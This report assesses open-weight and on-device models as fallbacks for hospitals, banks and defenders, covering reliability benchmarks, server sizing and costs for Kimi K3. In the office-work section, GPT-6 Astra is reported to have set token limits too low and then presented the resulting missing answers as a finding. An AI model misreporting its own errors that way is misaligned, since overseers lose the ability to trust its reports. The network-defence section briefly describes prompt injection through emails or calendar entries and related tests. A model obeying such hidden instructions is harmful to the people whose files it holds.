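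### How often a model is right every time

Essential functions depend more on how rarely a model gets simple tasks wrong than on what it can do at its best, which is what most benchmarks measure. Even rare errors matter because the same task comes up thousands of times and nobody wants to check each result carefully.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

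The weaker models in the test are more informative about fallbacks. Kelly and colleagues highlight twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including cheaper and faster ones. Each model could solve between 98.5% and 100% of the question groups at least some of the time, but the share solved every time ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6% across the models. A test of peak ability would have shown almost no difference between them, although some would be far more tiring to work with than others.

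Everyday error rates should be lower than these, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A fallback that reads typed records is therefore likely to be safer than one that reads photographs or scanned forms.

Those twelve models are all proprietary, but *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) also tested open models repeatedly. Its fictional data sets were generated with known causes and effects, and each has a story to explain it. In one, farmers decide whether to irrigate, depending on a subsidy and on soil that nobody has measured. The models had to analyse the data with code, and to decline to answer when the data couldn't settle the question. Each model took the exam three times. The results for 34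 of the questions, which had simple right or wrong answers, were as follows.

| | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (proprietary) | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (proprietary) | 26 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 18 | 10 | 6 |

A user could catch many of the errors in the middle column by running the model three times and passing any disagreement to a person, though this would take three times as much computing. The check would miss errors in the last column if the model gave the same wrong answer each time. With only 34 questions, the difference between GLM 5.3 and Opus 4.8 could be luck, but the difference between GLM 5.3 and Astra probably isn't.

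GLM 5.3 did better on the rest of the exam. Its typical error on numerical answers was about the same as Astra's, and it came second overall, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. (Safety refusals by the provider lowered Fable's score.) But it used about 236,000 tokens per task, counting text the software sent it repeatedly, compared with 5,100 for Astra. An organisation that switched from Astra to GLM 5.3 for this kind of analysis would have to process about 46 times as many tokens and still check more of the answers.

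Proprietary models are not reliable enough to work alone on open-ended jobs either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI repeated its office test in November with newer models, and that none of the six met its standard for employees. The mistakes can be hard to spot. Hong and colleagues describe how, in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An office that uses AI for such work already needs someone who can catch an error like that. After a switch to an open model, that person would have more errors to catch, so the office would probably get less done.

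### When the opponent has a better model

In a contest such as hacking, the best models can improve quickly. In July, CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the fix for each, and asked them to build the most powerful attack they could. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released later that year, gives a score of 100% on the same benchmark. OpenAI's set-up may have differed from CAISI's, but a defender who planned around the July scores would have been badly out of date within months.

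In practice, the gap is smaller for many defenders because proprietary models refuse some of their requests. CAISI tested the proprietary models without their outer layer of safeguards, which ordinary customers can't switch off. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when commercial models blocked its investigation of a break-in.

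Attackers can download open models too. In a controlled test, Epoch AI showed that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks exploited the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart point out that more than 200 million people use the browser. Both attackers and defenders would therefore still have AI if they lost access to proprietary models.

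How much a defender loses by falling back to a weaker model depends on whether attackers lose access too. If a large supplier goes down for everyone, attackers who relied on it also have to switch to something else, so neither side gains much of an advantage. If a government cuts off one country, or a supplier refuses one customer, the attackers keep the better model while the defender has to use the weaker one.

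Defenders have advantages that don't depend on the model. They know their own network, can read their own source code, and can disconnect an exposed machine while they work out what to do. An open model that helps them find and fix their most obvious flaws is worth having even when the attacker's model is better, although they can't be sure they have found every flaw the attacker will.

When an open model reads messages from strangers, an attacker may hide instructions in an email or calendar entry to make the model do something harmful, such as forward confidential files. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When software kept generating new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open models but not as long as the American proprietary ones. A hospital that lets such a model read incoming mail should limit what the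 model can do without a person's approval.

A bank that had to use a weaker language model could still detect fraud, though its investigators would be slower and somewhat easier to fool. Banks mostly screen card payments with small, specialised statistical models that score each transaction in a fraction of a second, and these would keep running if a language-model supplier failed. Language models help with related work, such as reading customers' messages, checking documents and writing up suspicious cases. A fraudster with a better model can produce letters and forged invoices that a weaker model accepts, but the bank can also check things the fraudster can't alter, such as the history of the receiving account, or telephone the customer.

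### Hospitals and service desks

An open model can probably draft clinical notes, and the best evidence is that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, wrote the draft notes in Alberta's pilot. That summer, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was briefly level with the best proprietary models on Epoch AI's index, and open models have improved a lot since. If GPT-4o's drafts were good enough for a doctor to correct, an open model of the right size has probably been good enough for about two years. This evidence is indirect, since general ability doesn't guarantee skill with medical conversations, and the notes also depend on a separate model that turns speech into text.

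There is more direct evidence for customer service. Signal65, a commercial analyst firm, scores models on the work of several office roles. GLM-5.2 led in customer operations until Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it in September 2026, and Signal65 still prefers GLM-5.2 on value for money for a service desk with well-organised data. It says that paying more for the stronger model avoids the last seven failures in every hundred. Seven misdirected enquiries in a hundred would do little harm to a shop but would be unacceptable on an emergency line, even though the work looks similar.

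A benchmark can't replace a trial on an organisation's own cases, and a trial needs more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose a hospital's doctors check n draft notes from an open model and find no serious errors. If the true serious error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean notes, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At Alberta's volume of 25,000 recorded sessions a month, that would still allow up to 250 serious errors a month for doctors to catch. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean notes, which is a good reason to run the trial before the supplier fails.

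The same cases should also go through the proprietary model, and the reviewers should not know which model wrote which note. If both models make the same number of serious errors, the hospital has a workable fallback for that task, regardless of how the models score on general indexes. If the open model makes more, the hospital will know how much extra checking to plan for.

### Systems that do not run on language models

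Some of the most critical systems use conventional software for their core work, not language models, so they don't need an open model as a fallback for it. In an electricity grid, sensors measure voltages and power flows, software uses equations to estimate the state of the network, and control signals adjust the output of power stations every few seconds. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and a language model would be too slow and unpredictable for that job. Railway signalling, pacemakers and the ledgers of payment systems also run on conventional software.

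The people who look after these systems may still depend on language models to maintain code, search manuals or watch for intruders. If those models disappeared, the power would stay on, but late repairs and missed security problems would slowly build up. If operators started letting AI agents change control settings directly, a grid would need a fallback for the agent as well as for the software.

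The verdicts below assume that an organisation can run one of the leading open models and keeps a person responsible for the results.

| Function | Standard required | Evidence on open models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting clinical notes | Fixed: quicker for a doctor to correct than to type | Indirect: a 2024 proprietary model did the job in Alberta, and open models have since passed that level | Probably yes, with a doctor's review |
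| Answering and routing routine enquiries | Fixed: the right answer or department, with emergencies going to a person | GLM-5.2 led Signal65's customer-operations role until September 2026 | Yes for ordinary enquiries |
| Maintaining software | Mostly fixed: the program works and passes its tests | Near parity on terminal work; a large shortfall on CAISI's test of rewriting whole programs | Yes for small repairs; large rewrites need an experienced engineer |
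| Finding facts in very long files | Fixed and strict: no relevant entry missed | 41% against 89% at a million tokens, from Mozilla | No in a single reading; possibly with good search software |
| Analysing data for decisions | Fixed: correct, and open about what the data can't show | GLM 5.3 right every time on 22 of 34 questions, GPT-6 Astra on 32, from Leban and colleagues | Only with an analyst checking |
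| Defending computer networks | Contest: depends on the attacker's model | Four to seven months behind in cyber skills, but fewer refusals | In part; weakest when only the attacker keeps frontier access |

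## The servers needed to run a leading open model

To run one of the largest open-weight models, a hospital needs at least one server with eight of the newest accelerators, the processor cards that run AI models. The cards need enough memory to hold the model. How many servers the hospital has to buy depends on the speed of that memory and the number of people using the model at once.

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because a chipmaker, a cloud company and the developers of serving software have published measurements of it. Moonshot AI released its weights on 27 July 2026. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size.

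### Whether the model fits

The space that a model's weights take up is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format for AI models, they would need 5.6 TB. Moonshot stores most of them in about four bits, which brings the download to 1.56 TB. AMD (2026), whose MI355X card is one of those that can run K3, added up the sizes of the parts:

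| Part of Kimi K3 | Size | Share used for any one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,446 GB | 16 of 896 in each layer |
| Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones | 72 GB | All |
| Shared experts | 24 GB | All |
| Everything else | 18 GB | Most |

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its 93 layers, a small router picks 16 of 896 sub-networks, called experts, to process each token, and two shared experts process every token. Each token therefore uses only about 104 billion of the parameters. But the next token may use different experts in every layer, so the cards have to keep all of them in memory. Loading experts from disk as needed would be far too slow. One token's experts come to about 26 GB, which would take over two seconds to load from a fast disk that delivers 10 GB a second.

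Eight Nvidia B300 cards, with 288 GB of memory each, have 2,304 GB in total, which leaves about 740 GB after loading K3. The older B200 has at most 192 GB, so eight have 1,536 GB, slightly less than the weights alone. Running K3 on B200s therefore takes sixteen cards, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here*, the launch guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

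| Card | Memory per card | Memory of eight | Cards needed for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 8 |

Twenty H100 cards would have enough memory for the weights, but the software can't split the model across twenty cards. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) explains that the number of cards must divide evenly into both K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. Sixteen cards would meet that requirement but have too little memory, and the next number that meets it is 32. Hyperstack, which rents out accelerators, ran K3 on 32 H100s in four servers, each needing a full copy of the download on disk.

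### Room for each user's text

The memory left over after loading the weights holds each user's context, which is the text the model is processing for them. The model stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a word. These results can take up a lot of memory when contexts are long.

K3's design keeps its record of the text fairly small. Only 24 of its layers store data for every token, while the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary, however long the text is. By AMD's figures, the record for a million-token context takes 14.5 GB when stored at eight bits per number. When eight cards split the model in the usual way, each holds a full copy of the record, for a total of 116 GB.

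By that arithmetic, the spare 740 GB on a B300 server would hold over six million tokens. But the software also needs working memory, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found room for 3.25 million. That is enough to draft notes for more than 400 doctors at once, if a consultation and its note together take 7,000 tokens. The same space would hold only about 23 sessions of a coding agent, a model that works through a long software task step by step. In real sessions recorded by SemiAnalysis, the median input at each step was 142,000 tokens.

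Memory for contexts also limits Hyperstack's H100 setup. The server accepted requests of up to K3's full million tokens, but according to its log it had room for only 140,352 tokens across all users. That is enough to hold about one of those coding sessions or twenty notes.

### The speed limit for a single user

To produce a token, the cards have to read from memory every parameter that the token uses. The arithmetic on each parameter takes very little time by comparison, so for a single user the reading sets an upper limit:

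tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

If all 104 billion active parameters took up four bits each, they would come to 52 GB. The real figure is much higher because Moonshot reduced only the routed experts to about four bits and left the rest at 16. From AMD's table, a token needs 26 GB of routed experts and about 111 GB of everything else, or 137 GB in total. (This leaves out the parts that process images and the table in which each input token looks up a single row.)

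AMD rates its card at 8 TB of memory reads per second, and the B300 is about as fast. Eight cards can therefore read 64 TB a second:

64,000 GB per second / 137 GB ≈ 467 tokens per second

vLLM measured 111 tokens a second on eight Nvidia cards, less than a quarter of the limit. On sixteen it measured 118, although twice as many cards can read twice as fast. Something other than memory bandwidth must therefore take up most of the time. At 111 tokens a second each token takes 9 milliseconds, and reading the weights accounts for about 2 of them. Much of the rest probably goes on coordination, because the cards share the work of every layer and have to combine their results before they can start the next. vLLM's developers sped up the whole process by 7% to 8% just by rearranging one of these exchanges.

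A speed of 111 tokens a second is still quick for a person waiting on an answer. A draft note that takes 2,000 tokens, including the model's intermediate reasoning, would be ready in 18 seconds.

Speculative decoding increases the speed further. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens (seven in vLLM's setup), and K3 checks them all in one pass, keeping those that come before the first one it rejects. A single pass can therefore produce several tokens without lowering output quality. This raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen cards, and from 111 to 331 on eight.

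The improvement depends on how predictable the text is, and vLLM's test used predictable text. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and similar work but only 2.6 on creative writing. If each pass takes equally long, creative writing would run at about 200 tokens a second. Clinical notes have a standard structure but details specific to each patient, so they may fall in between.

### Serving many people at once

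When several people use a server, it processes their next tokens together in a batch. It has to read the attention layers and shared experts only once for the whole batch. Each token picks its own routed experts, however, so a larger batch needs more of them. If every token picks evenly and independently, a batch of n tokens uses this share of the routed experts:

share = 1 − (55/56)^n

The fraction is 55/56 because a token skips 880 of every 896 experts. The table gives the resulting upper limits for eight cards, without speculative decoding.

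| People served at once | Routed experts read | Data read per pass | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 GB | 467 | 467 |
| 8 | 13% | 305 GB | 210 | 1,680 |
| 64 | 68% | 1,100 GB | 58 | 3,700 |
| 256 | 99% | 1,540 GB | 41 | 10,600 |

With 256 people, the server could produce 23 times as much text in total as it could for one, but each person's text would arrive about an eleventh as fast. Real speeds would be lower because these limits ignore coordination and the time spent reading new input. The trade-off also appears in practice. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens per second per card on a large system set up to maximize total output, compared with 14 per card for a single user on eight cards. It doesn't specify whether the higher figure includes input tokens. Commercial hosts also share their cards between customers, and *Kimi K3 Reveals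 How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives a speed of 62 tokens per second for the hosted model.

An underused server is therefore expensive per token. A commercial host can fill its batches with requests from customers in many time zones, but a hospital's server will sit nearly idle at night. The cost per token matters less for a fallback, which the hospital buys for emergencies.

Long sessions can cancel out the benefit of batches. When SemiAnalysis replayed its recorded coding sessions on a B300 server, total output rose only until eight sessions were running at once. The memory for contexts had filled up, so the server kept discarding one session's stored results to make room for another's, then had to process the text again when the first session resumed. It could reuse less than 10% of its earlier work, although 95% was possible in theory. At the median length, that means processing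 almost 130,000 tokens at each step instead of about 7,000.

One remedy is to move idle contexts to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. The deployment instructions in vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* include a setup with two AMD servers, one processing input and the other generating output. The pair runs 48 sessions at once with 2.4 TB of ordinary memory set aside on the input server. A hospital that buys accelerators for long agent tasks should therefore also budget for plenty of ordinary memory.

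### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Eight cards can run K3, but according to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more, connected by very fast links, because the model runs more efficiently that way. The efficiency gain comes mostly from how the software divides up the model.

On a single server, the software usually cuts every expert into eight slices and puts one slice on each card. All the cards work on every token, so each user gets a quick response. But the routed experts take up 181 GB of memory on each card, and each card must also hold its own copy of every user's context. The space for contexts therefore runs out early, which limits the batch size.

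With 64 cards, the software can put whole experts on different cards instead. Each card then holds 14 of the 896 experts in each layer. These take up 23 GB, and much of the freed memory can go to contexts. The software can also assign each user to one card or a small group of cards, so it doesn't have to store the same context on every card, and so many more people can share each pass through the model.

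This arrangement creates heavy traffic between cards. A token's sixteen experts may sit on sixteen different cards, so its data has to travel out and back in every layer. According to vLLM, the network can then limit how fast each user receives text. Ordinary office networking would be a severe bottleneck, and eight servers in eight hospitals are a poor substitute for the same 64 cards in one room with fast links.

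A small hospital has little use for 64 cards, but a regional health service with dozens of hospitals might have enough work for them. It would get more work from each card by sharing one cluster among its hospitals than by giving each hospital a server. The hospitals would then depend on their connection to the cluster, so they would still want a smaller system on site for the most urgent work.

### Using fewer bits

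K3 fits on one server because of quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits. A four-bit number can take only 16 values. To make better use of them, K3's format, MXFP4, groups parameters into blocks of 32 and gives each block a shared 8-bit scale. This averages 4.25 bits per parameter, so K3's 2.72 trillion routed-expert parameters take up the 1,446 GB listed in AMD's table.

Rounding a finished model's parameters this coarsely normally reduces its accuracy somewhat. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation published with the weights, explains that the developers simulated the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model could adjust to it. A hospital that runs the standard download should therefore get roughly the quality Moonshot advertises. The vLLM project checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and measured a score of 93.9%,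 compared with the 93.5% Moonshot had reported.

Rounding further would allow cheaper machines. K3 would need about 1.2 TB of memory with three-bit experts and fit on eight B200s, or about 0.9 TB with two-bit experts and fit on eight H200s. But each parameter would then have only eight or four possible values, while Moonshot trained the model for sixteen. The loss in accuracy is hard to predict and could easily differ between tasks, so a hospital should treat such a version as a different model and test it on its own cases. A smaller model that its developer trained for the available memory may well be the safer choice.

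A smaller file also doesn't guarantee that a model runs faster. The H100 has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so Hyperstack's software expands each block of parameters to 16 bits just before using it. Storing the parameters in four bits saves memory, but expanding them adds work. SemiAnalysis found that even on the newer B200, earlier Kimi models cost about two and a half times as much per token in an older four-bit format as in one that the card handles directly.

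Users can also save computing by having the model reason less. K3 always writes out intermediate reasoning, but users can set its effort to low, high or maximum, the default. Moonshot's published scores are all for maximum effort, so a hospital that chose low effort to serve more people in an emergency could not assume that those scores still applied.

### Checking other models

The same server can run several successive models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, a later stage in which a developer improves a model's behaviour on particular kinds of task. The new model still has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it fits on the same servers if Moonshot has stored them in the same format. It also replaces some of K3's attention with a kind that uses fewer computing resources. vLLM supported the model from its release day, with an option to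 store contexts at four bits.

According to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, K3.1 Pro scored about 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, up from K3's 44. A hospital that bought a server for K3 in the summer could have upgraded in November by downloading K3.1 Pro and testing it on the same server.

However, Huxiu reports that Moonshot plans to make its next flagship model larger, so it may not fit on one B300 server. With 300 GB reserved for contexts and working memory, the server can hold about 2,000 GB of weights, or at most 3.8 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each. A five-trillion-parameter model would require a second server. Huxiu also reports that Moonshot is developing a Flash version, a label developers usually give to their faster and cheaper models.

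The same arithmetic applies to the other leading open models, such as GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo. The hospital should first check the size of the weight file. The number of parameters alone can mislead, because for the same model, a file with 16 bits per parameter is almost four times as large as one with 4.25. A B300 server can hold a file of up to about 2 TB, and a server with eight H200s can hold one of perhaps 900 GB. The hospital should then check the number of active parameters, which affects speed, and how much memory the model needs for each token of context.

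### Sizing a system for one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants enough capacity to replace its proprietary models on a normal weekday, with the following use:

- 400 doctors have 15 notes each drafted, for a total of 6,000. Each note takes 5,000 tokens of input, mostly the transcript, and 2,000 tokens of output, including reasoning.
- 1,000 other staff make 20 requests each, such as summarising a document or answering a letter. Each request takes 8,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output.
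- The busiest hour has 15% of the day's work.

That makes 190 million tokens of input and 42 million of output a day. In the busiest hour, the system has to process about 7,900 input tokens a second and generate 1,750 output tokens a second. If each person should get at least 40 tokens a second, it will generate responses for about 44 people at a time. Their contexts total roughly 400,000 tokens, an eighth of what a B300 server can hold.

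The number of passes per second is a tighter limit. By the formula for batches, 44 simultaneous tokens use 55% of the routed experts, so each pass reads about 900 GB and takes at least 14 milliseconds. Judging by vLLM's single-user result, coordination adds another 7 milliseconds, for a total of 21 milliseconds per pass, or about 48 passes a second. The server could then write about 2,100 tokens a second, not much more than the 1,750 it needs.

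Input is less of a problem, because the server can process many tokens of a document together. Each token needs about two operations per active parameter, so processing 7,900 tokens a second takes roughly 1.6 quadrillion operations a second. That is about 2% of the peak AMD claims for eight of its cards. The share would be several times larger in practice, because the 16-bit parts of the model run more slowly, but still modest.

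One server might therefore be just enough, with no margin for a busier day. Buying two would be sensible, especially because a server can break down. If one failed during an emergency, the hospital could suspend general office requests and use the other server for the notes, which need only 500 tokens a second in the busiest hour.

Long agent sessions would require considerably more hardware. If 20 programmers and security staff each ran one coding agent, they would need three servers of their own, given SemiAnalysis's limit of eight sessions per server. Those 20 people could then need more hardware than the other 1,400. It would be cheaper to add ordinary memory, as in vLLM's two-server design, or to let fewer people run agents during an emergency.

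The yearly cost depends mainly on prices the hospital would have to get from suppliers. The estimate below uses an assumed price of $600,000 per server to show which items matter most. A real quote could be much higher because memory chips are in short supply.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | $600,000 each, replaced after four years | $300,000 |
| Electricity | 14 kW per server plus 30% for cooling, at $0.12 per kWh | $38,000 |
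| Staff | Two engineers at a full cost of $200,000 each | $400,000 |
| Total | | $738,000 |

Electricity adds little to the total cost, but a hospital's server room may need building work before it can power and cool 28 kW of equipment. Staff cost more than the machines. Two engineers can't cover every night of the year, so they would have to share that duty with the hospital's other technical staff.

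The hospital does need people with the right skills, because some mistakes produce no error message. vLLM's instructions warn that a certain combination of settings on AMD cards can silently corrupt the output. Its launch guide for K3 also notes that the reuse of stored context is off by default. A team that missed this would have a server that worked but wasted most of its computation on long sessions. The guide adds that K3 occasionally writes its requests to other software in the wrong format, so the hospital's programs need to check for this and retry.

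Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its hosted K3.1 Pro, according to Huxiu. At those prices, the hospital's weekday use would cost $800 a day, or about $290,000 a year if weekend use were just as high. Running its own servers would cost about two and a half times as much. The extra $450,000 or so a year is in effect an insurance premium, and the hospital would pay even more if it kept its proprietary service for daily use and left the servers on standby.

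Renting accelerators only when needed is much cheaper. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, which comes to about $46,000 for the 30 days that American federal agencies must be able to sustain their essential functions. A full year at that rate would cost $560,000, nearly as much as the assumed price of a new B300 server. But that was a spot price, and a provider can take spot capacity back whenever it needs the machines or another customer pays more. The four servers also communicated over ordinary Ethernet, which probably makes them slow for many users.

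### What smaller machines can run

Most hospitals don't need the largest open model for every task, and less capable models run on much cheaper machines. In September 2026, Mozilla used Artificial Analysis's index to compare the best open models for different sizes of machine. The best open model of any size scored three points below the leading proprietary model. The best one that runs on a single server was ten points below the top of the index, and the best one for a single card was 23 points below.

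Mozilla's single-server category apparently doesn't include K3, which was among the top open models at the time and would have made the gap smaller. Leaving it out is reasonable for most organisations, since few have a B300 server. But a hospital willing to buy the newest hardware can do better than Mozilla's figure, as long as it doesn't have to serve many long sessions at once.

Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from April 2026, can run on a more ordinary server. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* gives instructions for a setup with four B300 cards, half as many as K3 needs, and another with eight of AMD's older cards. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, covers a single Nvidia server with eight H200s. Using K2.6 instead of K3 means giving up a few months of progress, and K2.6 was already at least half a year behind proprietary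 models on Epoch AI's index in May.

A single card with 80 GB of memory can hold at most about 150 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each, and somewhat fewer once memory is set aside for contexts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits within that limit. It scores well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a leading proprietary model about as old as the GPT-4o that wrote Alberta's draft notes. A hospital therefore has good reason to include a model of that size in its trial before paying for eight cards.

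| Machine | What it can run | Distance from the top of the index, September 2026 | Reasonable use as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 64 or more new cards | K3 or K3.1 Pro for many users | About 3 points for the best open model | A health service, large bank or government department |
| One server with eight B300s | K3 or K3.1 Pro, with limited room for long sessions | About 3 points for the best open model | One hospital's notes and office work |
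| One more ordinary server | Models such as Kimi K2.6 | About 10 points | Most routine work, with more checking on hard tasks |
| One data-centre card | Models of up to about 150 billion parameters | About 23 points | Draft notes, summaries and routing of enquiries, after a trial |

The index's scale can change from month to month. K3 scored 57 when it was announced in July but 44 in the comparison Huxiu published in October. The model was the same, so the company must have made the index harder in between. The 11 points that K3.1 Pro gained in the autumn therefore aren't the same size as the ten points in Mozilla's September figures.

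A hospital could also use a single card, which might draft notes and route enquiries for a fraction of the price of a full server, and rent a larger system for the few tasks that need K3. If rented capacity were unavailable, the hospital would lose the analysis and software work but could still draft notes.

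## What phones and personal computers can take over

Phones and personal computers are the cheapest fallback, because people already own them and no supplier has to keep them running. A well-equipped desktop computer can answer most everyday questions and can probably draft clinical notes. A phone can do simpler jobs, though slowly. Neither is a good substitute for a server on long agent tasks.

Claims about how much AI work these devices could take over range from most of it to almost none, partly because people mix up three quantities:

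- The share of queries that devices could answer. In a large test of 2025 models, the best single model managed 71%.
- The share of queries that devices do answer. There seems to be no good measurement of this.
- The share of all inference computing that happens on devices. This is probably very small. The consulting firm Deloitte (2025) predicted that data centres would still do most of it in 2026.

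Devices can take over a large share of requests but only a small share of the computing, because some requests take much more computing than others. Deloitte cites an estimate that a model reasoning at length uses over 100 times as much computing as one summarising an email. Suppose an office makes 90 simple requests that use one unit of computing each and 10 hard ones that use 100 units each. If devices took over all the simple requests, they would handle 90% of the requests but only 90 of the 1,090 units of computing, or about 8%.

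### How many queries a device could answer

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million queries. Roughly half were real prompts people had typed into ChatGPT. Most of the rest were reasoning questions with known answers, largely in science and mathematics, and about 38,500 came from two sets of exam questions. All were single-turn, with no follow-up questions. The models had at most 20 billion active parameters, few enough for a personal computer to run at a reasonable speed.

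At least one local model succeeded on 88.7% of the queries. The best single model's success rate rose steeply over two years:

| Year | Best local model | Machine | Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 card | 24 GB | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada card | 48 GB | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 128 GB | 71.3% |

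Most of the rise in the table came from better models, although the machines also got bigger. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 66.7%, and it would have fitted on the 2023 card because its 22 billion parameters take up only about 12 GB at 4.25 bits each.

The 88.7% figure assumes that something picks a model that will get the answer right, separately for each query. This can produce a high score even from random guesses. On one of the exam sets, where each question has ten possible answers, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88% of the time. The effect on the 88.7% figure is smaller because real models don't guess at random and often make the same mistakes. Still, it helped the local models as a group beat the proprietary ones on three of the four sets of questions, since there were more than 20 local models and only three proprietary ones. Saad-Falcon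 and colleagues acknowledge this. (They also report two different figures for the reasoning questions, 88.3% in the main results and 63.0% in an appendix table, perhaps because the table covers fewer models.) Someone with one computer and no way to know which model will be right should expect something closer to 71%.

The chat results depend on a lenient test. An AI judge compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, and a tie counted as a success. gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2%, while GPT-5, OpenAI's leading proprietary model at the time, scored 81.9%. This more likely means that the test can't distinguish between good models than that the small gpt-oss-120b was better at conversation.

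Averaged over the same four question sets, the proprietary models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored 80.3% and 78.9%, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 72.0%. A user who switched from the best proprietary model to gpt-oss-120b on a 128 GB desktop would have got about eight fewer correct answers per hundred questions overall, and 18 fewer per hundred on the reasoning questions.

The queries are also a poor sample of essential work. Nearly half of the ChatGPT prompts concerned arts, entertainment and media, while 1.8% resembled the work of doctors and other health professionals. In that medical category, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 48.0% of the graduate-level exam questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues left out prompts longer than 32,000 characters, so their results don't show whether a desktop could summarise a long patient file.

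### Agent tasks on a desktop

The appendix to the same study covers 245 multi-step tasks. In 165 of them, a general assistant had to use tools to find an answer, and the other 80 came from a version of Terminal-Bench. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran open models on a 128 GB Apple desktop and on a server with eight H100 cards.

| Tasks | Model | Desktop | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% |
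| General assistant | Qwen3-30B | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Terminal | MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Terminal | gpt-oss-120b | 28.2% | 30.4% |

The desktop scored only about two points lower each time, which is within the margin of error, but took roughly eleven times as long. Both columns show the same open models, so the table measures the effect of moving a model to a smaller machine, including the loss from storing it in fewer bits. It doesn't show that a desktop can do agent work almost as well as a proprietary service, and the best of these models failed most of the tasks on either machine. Kimi K3, which needs a server, scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench in 2026, though possibly on a different version of the benchmark. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe their experiment as a sanity check.

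### How much devices do today

A model on someone's laptop can answer a question without contacting any company, so no provider can count the answers. Most of the available information on actual use comes from industry analysts.

In *Agents at the Edge*, a set of slides from the market research firm IDC, Mainelli and Ma (2026) judge that the first AI-capable devices shifted little inference from the cloud, though they give no figure. They blame operating-system makers for promising more than they delivered, and software developers for not using the devices' neural processing units (NPUs), which are circuits designed for running AI models. They add that the expected savings hadn't appeared and that cloud models were much better.

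Deloitte forecast that almost all computing in 2026 would happen in large data centres or on expensive company-owned servers, rather than on PCs and phones. It considers NPUs powerful enough only for one-shot requests such as summarising an email. This is also an industry estimate, made before the year began.

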